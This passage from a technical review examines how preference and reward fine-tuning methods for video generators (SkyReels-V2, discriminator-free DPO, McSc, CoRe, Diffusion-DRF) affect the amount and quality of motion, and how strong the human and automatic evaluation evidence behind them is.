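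Comparing one output per prompt can also hide a loss of variety, because viewers can't see how much the outputs for a prompt differ. Xue and colleagues observed that after tuning, Flux tended to produce similar pictures from different random seeds. They didn't report testing whether the video models lost variety too. When they trained Flux only on HPSv2.1, the pictures looked unnatural and oily, and adding a second reward for matching the text helped prevent this.

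### Preference pairs about motion in SkyReels-V2

In *SkyReels-V2* (2025), the SkyReels team at Skywork AI says its generator handled large movements badly and sometimes broke the laws of physics, for example by making a basketball rise when it should fall. The team aimed its preference training at motion alone, so it wanted pairs of clips that were similar in visual quality and fit to the prompt.

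Part of the data came from professional annotators. They threw out pairs whose clips differed in content or clearly differed in visual quality, and pairs in which the subject was unclear or too small or the background too complex. This removed almost 80% of the pairs. They then added up penalty points for faults in each remaining clip:

| Fault | Points each time |
|---|---|
| Too little motion | 1 |
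| Too much motion | 2 |
| Distorted subject | 3 |
| Distorted local detail | 1 |
| Violation of basic physics | 3 |
| Impossible interaction | 2 |
| Unnatural or monotonous movement | 1 |

Penalising too little motion improves on criteria that ignore it, but the scoring still favours restrained motion. Suppose one clip shows a sprinter jogging with barely moving arms, and another shows her at full speed with a leg that briefly separates from her body. The slow clip gets one penalty point and the fast one gets three, so the slow clip wins. The pairs are matched on visual quality and content but not on the amount of motion, which DenseDPO held nearly constant.

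The team made further pairs automatically, with a real video as the winner and a degraded version as the loser. It made some losers by adding noise to the real video and regenerating it, or by generating a new clip from the video's first frame or caption. It also played some clips backwards and changed the frame sampling of others so that they moved too much or too little. Pairs with a slowed-down loser train against the slow-clip bias, but the team doesn't say how many there were.

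The two sources together supplied 30,000 pairs for training a motion reward model. This model doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can't distinguish a slow walk that the user wanted from a failed attempt at a sprint. For the DPO stage, the generator made eight clips per prompt, and the team paired the clips with the highest and lowest motion scores. It used motion score alone, without the annotators' check for similar visual quality. The team ran three rounds of DPO with 20,000 training examples each and generated new clips for every round, which avoids the stale pairs that StepFun blamed for its stalled progress.

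### Motion scores against rival models

Twenty professional evaluators scored SkyReels-V2 and its rivals from one to five on a set of 1,020 prompts:

| Model | Following instructions | Consistency | Visual quality | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyReels-V2 | 3.15 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 2.74 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 2.91 | 3.31 | 3.54 | 2.71 |
| Kling 1.6 | 2.77 | 3.05 | 3.39 | 2.76 |
| HunyuanVideo | 2.64 | 2.81 | 3.20 | 2.61 |

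Wan2.1 is the model most similar to SkyReels-V2, which uses the same architecture but with the main network retrained from scratch. SkyReels-V2 scores only 0.03 higher on motion quality, which the preference training targeted, and 0.24 higher on following instructions, which the SkyReels team attributes to its captioning system. If clip scores vary by about one point, the margin of error on a difference between two models is roughly 0.09, so the difference in motion quality is too small to separate them.

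The comparison with Wan2.1 doesn't show whether the motion training worked. Without it, SkyReels-V2 might have scored well below Wan2.1, or exactly the same. The team also trained the model in two more stages after DPO, one for long videos and one at higher resolution, and either could have changed the motion in its videos.

The evaluators' criteria for motion quality include "motion dynamism", meaning varied and expressive movement, but the detailed scoring guide defines all five levels by smoothness, stuttering and naturalness. An evaluator who follows the guide can give a five to a clip in which very little happens. The report and its appendices include no human evaluation comparing the model before and after DPO. They also omit VBench's dynamic degree score, giving only the total score and its two main parts.

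### Verdicts

There is too little information to decide whether Step-Video-T2V's gain passes the checks. The 55% score is probably higher than chance would explain, and the shared starting noise makes the comparison fair, but the test measured neither the amount of motion nor temporal artefacts. Asking raters a separate question about movement would be especially useful because StepFun has released the model's weights and the preference labels came from whole clips with different seeds.

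For both video models, artists preferred clips from the DanceGRPO-tuned versions, but the size of that preference is shown only in a chart. The higher motion-quality scores come from the reward that training optimised, and they can't be used to measure how much the clips move.

SkyReels-V2 uses preference pairs that target motion faults more carefully than most, and some of them penalise slow movement. But its evaluators scored the model only after it was finished, so there is no human comparison of the model before and after reward fine-tuning.

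## McSc, discriminator-free DPO and CoRe: methods meant to prevent lost motion or artefacts

The SkyReels team made some of its preference pairs by damaging real videos. *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, April 2025) built a whole training set that way. McSc, CoRe and Diffusion-DRF later made other changes to the training signal, meant to prevent lost motion or reward hacking. People judged the results of three of the last four methods.

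### Real videos against damaged copies

Ordinary DPO needs a large number of generated clips and someone, or some program, to rank them. Cheng and colleagues report that CogVideoX takes about 550 seconds on an H100 graphics processor to generate one 720p video, so 10,000 clips would take over 1,500 hours. Their method does without both the generated clips and the ranking. The real video is always the winner, and an edited copy of it is always the loser:

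| Edit | Fault it imitates | Frame-to-frame change |
|---|---|---|
| Playing the video backwards | Illogical movement | Same as the original |
| Shuffling blocks of up to a fifth of the frames | Incoherent movement | Larger where the order breaks |
| Blur, colour shift or added noise | Poor picture quality | Similar, or larger with noise |
| An edit to the order and one to the picture | Both kinds of fault together | Same or larger |

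Training then combines two losses:

total loss = DPO loss + λ × ordinary training loss on the real video

The DPO loss falls when the model gets better at predicting the real video relative to the damaged copy. The model could lower this loss just by getting worse at predicting the damaged copy, so the second loss keeps it close to real footage.

Both clips in a pair come from the same video, so a slow clip can't win by having fewer faults than a fast one. But none of the losing clips is a slowed or frozen copy, and the shuffled ones change more between frames than the winning clips do. The pairs therefore penalise disorder but don't directly penalise stillness. Some edits also make poor losing clips. A swaying tree, for example, looks much the same when the video is reversed. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits imitate generated faults imperfectly. Reversing a video of someone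 walking, for instance, doesn't deform their legs.

In an evaluation of a fine-tuned CogVideoX-2B, 30 participants scored clips from one to five. A single motion score covered whether the video was "almost static", whether its movement fit common understanding, and whether the movement was continuous and smooth.

| Model | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.12 | 2.32 | 3.92 |
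| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.98 | 2.92 | 3.97 |
| Discriminator-free DPO | 3.51 | 3.93 | 4.02 |

The first question covers the amount of motion, but it fits poorly with a scale on which five is best, because a participant who answered it literally would give a still video a high score. The combined score also doesn't show whether the gain of 1.61 points came from more movement or from cleaner movement. Cheng and colleagues describe their examples from ordinary fine-tuning as tending towards static frames, yet participants scored that model's motion above the base model's. Either the examples are untypical or participants gave more weight to smoothness than to the amount of motion.

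The study's description doesn't include the number of prompts or clips. If average scores vary by about one point from clip to clip, ten clips per model would be enough to distinguish the motion gain from chance. The gain in visual quality would require about 50, and the 0.10 gain in text match would require nearly 800.

### McSc changes the weights

Wu and colleagues dealt with the bias towards slow clips by matching the motion within each pair. *McSc* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead allows pairs with unequal motion and adjusts how much each clip counts.

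McSc first trains a reward model on labels from five public datasets, including those of VisionReward, LiFT and VideoDPO. The model learns to judge one dimension at a time, with written reasons, and then to compare two whole videos. On VisionReward's test pairs, it agrees with people a little over 81% of the time when ties are left out, compared with 72.1% for VisionReward. Its motion scores were negatively correlated with its other quality scores, so choosing winners by overall score would favour clips with little motion.

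For each prompt, the program pairs the clip with the highest overall score and the one with the lowest. It then compares their scores for object motion and camera motion:

winner's weight = 0.5 + σ( winner's object motion − loser's object motion + winner's camera motion − loser's camera motion )

loser's weight = 2 − winner's weight

The same function σ appears in the ordinary DPO loss, where the weights now multiply the winner's and the loser's terms:

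−log σ( −β × [ winner's weight × (W − W′) − loser's weight × (L − L′) ] )

| Winner's total motion score minus the loser's | Winner's weight | Loser's weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| +2 | 1.38 | 0.62 |

Yang and colleagues explain that a winner with little motion counts for less, which weakens the pull towards slow clips. But in the first row of the table, training moves the model towards the slow winner with a weight of 0.62 and away from the lively loser with a weight of 1.38. Both changes favour less motion, and their weights still add up to 2, as in ordinary DPO.

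The formula gives lively clips more weight than slow ones, whether they win or lose. This may help the generator learn to distinguish good fast movement from bad, but it doesn't simply discount slow winners. Applying the smaller weight to both clips would be a more direct correction.

The VBench scores for VideoCrafter2 are encouraging but leave the effect of the weights uncertain:

| Training | Dynamic degree | Motion smoothness |
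|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.50 | 97.73 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on winners | 40.06 | 96.15 |
| VideoDPO | 32.64 | 92.18 |
| McSc, object motion only | 40.57 | 96.07 |
| McSc, camera motion only | 38.65 | 95.33 |
| McSc, both | 43.26 | 97.88 |

The full method keeps the base model's dynamic degree. However, the motion scores for the base model and VideoDPO are identical to those in the VideoDPO paper, so they don't independently confirm the doubtful loss of motion reported there. If each model produced 360 clips, differences of less than about seven points could be due to chance, including all the differences between the three McSc versions. The table also lacks a model trained on McSc's own pairs with equal weights, which would separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the new labels.

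Viewers compared 100 groups of videos on instruction following, motion, visual quality and overall preference. Yang and colleagues report that McSc did better on all four. The chart's caption calls the second aspect "motion dynamic", while the main text calls it "motion quality", so it is unclear whether viewers judged the amount of motion or its quality. The text doesn't give the wording of the questions, the number of raters or the percentages. If there were no ties, McSc would again need 60 wins out of 100 to rule out chance.

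Viewers compared McSc with VideoDPO and with the model fine-tuned on winning clips, but not with the base model. Only automatic scores therefore support the claim that McSc preserves the base model's motion, and those scores don't measure what viewers perceive.

### How far reward and motion can part

A frozen reward model can become unreliable as the generator changes. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a reward model that scores partly denoised, compressed video instead of finished frames. This model is fast, but the generator can quickly exploit it. With no other restraint, the videos blurred by step 15, the reward approached its maximum within about 20 updates, and the videos had collapsed by step 100.

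Adding the ordinary training loss slowed the damage. In one such run, with the reward model frozen, VBench gave these results:

| Training step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

The dynamic degree scores are consistent with a sample of 72 clips, of which 49 moved at the start and 20 at the end. The 95% interval for the fall is about 25 to 55 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. At step 500, the reward, picture quality and consistency scores gave little cause for concern, although dynamic degree had already fallen by 14 points.

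Over-optimisation can lower image quality before it removes motion. Elsewhere in the same paper, a model tuned for 500 steps against a frozen reward kept its dynamic degree at about 68 while its imaging quality fell to 60.01, so measuring motion alone would not have revealed the failure.

### Updating the reward during training

CoRe keeps retraining the reward model on the generator's latest clips. Each round has two stages:

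1. The generator stays fixed while the scoring part of the reward model takes ten training steps. It learns to score a preferred reference clip above both a new generated clip and a less preferred reference clip.
2. The scoring part stays fixed while the generator takes one step, using the gradient of the updated reward.

The less preferred clip is included so that the reward model learns to judge quality, not only to recognise generated video. Su and colleagues call the reference clips real, but they took them from VideoDPO's pairs, which are generated clips ranked by automatic scores. The reward model may therefore learn what good movement looks like partly from another generator's output.

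Updating the reward wasn't enough by itself. In one run, dynamic degree first rose to 89.67 and then fell to 19.44 by step 750, while smoothness rose from 96.89 to 99.15. That version gave the generator a fixed target score of 0.9, which it never reached, so the reward pushed it at every step. CoRe instead compares each generated clip with the preferred reference clip for the same prompt:

reward loss = max( 0, reference clip's score − generated clip's score )

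The push towards a higher score stops once the generated clip scores as high as the reference clip. This happened on 44% of the generator's training steps and kept dynamic degree near its original level, at 69.44. A further loss term pulls the network's internal representation of the generated clip towards that of the reference clip. Su and colleagues report that the generator then copies the reference clip's camera and object motion, which raises dynamic degree by another 12 to 15 points.

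The final model reached a dynamic degree of 86.72, but its imaging quality fell to 64.40, almost as low as in the frozen-reward run at step 1,000. Subject consistency fell from 96.35 to 92.89. The average of six VBench scores rose from 81.38 to 84.05, entirely because dynamic degree increased, while the average of the other five fell by about half a point.

Su and colleagues report only automatic scores and example frames, which can't show whether viewers see livelier movement or notice the loss of picture quality. The lower consistency could mean that subjects move further, that they deform more often, or both.

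### Diffusion-DRF and 9,600 judgements

*Diffusion-DRF* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, as a frozen judge. The judge answers questions about whether a clip matches its prompt, obeys physical laws and has a clean picture, rather than giving a single score. For the questions on physics and picture quality, it also receives a real video with the same caption. Training adjusts the video model so that the judge is more likely to produce the expected answer and a short explanation, and passes the gradient back through the last four denoising steps.

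The group added the questions about picture quality after the generator had learned to wash out detail, which left fewer flaws for the judge to detect. The finished method delays over-optimisation, but the videos still collapse after about 3,000 steps. The judge receives only ten frames from each 49-frame clip, so it can miss brief flicker.

The human study has unusually complete statistics. The base model and the tuned model each generated three clips for each of 200 prompts, using the same random seeds. Sixteen annotators compared all 600 pairs without knowing which model made which clip. They preferred the tuned model in 29% of judgements and the base model in 17%, and called the other 54% ties.

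The lead is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 5 to 19 that accounts for repeated prompts and annotators. If all 9,600 judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.3 points instead of 7. Roughly 350 independent judgements would give an interval as wide as the published one.

Annotators judged only whether the clip showed what the prompt described, including actions and interactions. By that criterion, a clip should be marked down for leaving out a jump, but not necessarily for showing a slow one, and flicker should not count. The VBench-2.0 motion rationality score rose from 37.36 to 40.23, but it measures whether movement makes sense, not how much there is.

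### Too much motion

Methods that reward motion directly can fail in the opposite way. DOLLAR's videos filled with drifting noise when VBench's dynamic degree was the reward, and a shaking camera would raise that score too. *Rebalancing Reference Frame Dominance to Improve Motion in Image-to-Video Models* (2026) reports dynamic degree from both VBench and VideoScore, which guards against the quirks of one measure. But both measures are automatic, and a high score on both doesn't show that the prompt called for the movement.

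McSc runs this risk because its formula adds object motion and camera motion. For example, if the prompt is for a galloping horse, the winner might score one point lower on object motion and one point higher on camera motion. The differences would cancel and both clips would get a weight of 1, even if the horse barely moved in the winner. CoRe can likewise copy a camera movement that isn't in the prompt.

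None of the four studies tests separately for needless camera movement or shaking. Discriminator-free DPO's question about smoothness should catch some shaking, but it would not catch a smooth, pointless pan. McSc's smoothness score stayed close to the base model's, which is mild evidence against severe shaking. CoRe's smoothness score fell from 98.66 to 97.61, which means the average interpolation error rose by almost 80%. More movement or jerkier movement could explain the increase.

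*Latent Temporal Discrepancy as Motion Prior* (2026) uses no reward, but changes the weights in ordinary training to improve motion. Three annotators compared 460 pairs of clips and selected reasons for their choices. When they preferred the new method, the main reason was object motion. Evaluations of reward fine-tuning could also ask for reasons. Adding "unwanted camera movement" as an option, and including prompts for a fixed camera or a still scene, would test whether training introduces unwanted motion.

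### Verdicts

There is not enough information to judge discriminator-free DPO. The rise in its motion score is probably too large to be due to chance, but the study's size is unknown and the score mixes the amount of motion with its quality.

McSc has no human comparison with its base model and CoRe has no human study, so neither provides evidence that people prefer the fine-tuned model to the base model.

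Diffusion-DRF's gain in matching the prompt is larger than chance would explain. Annotators judged neither the amount of motion nor temporal artefacts, so there is not enough information to tell whether the gain passes the other checks.
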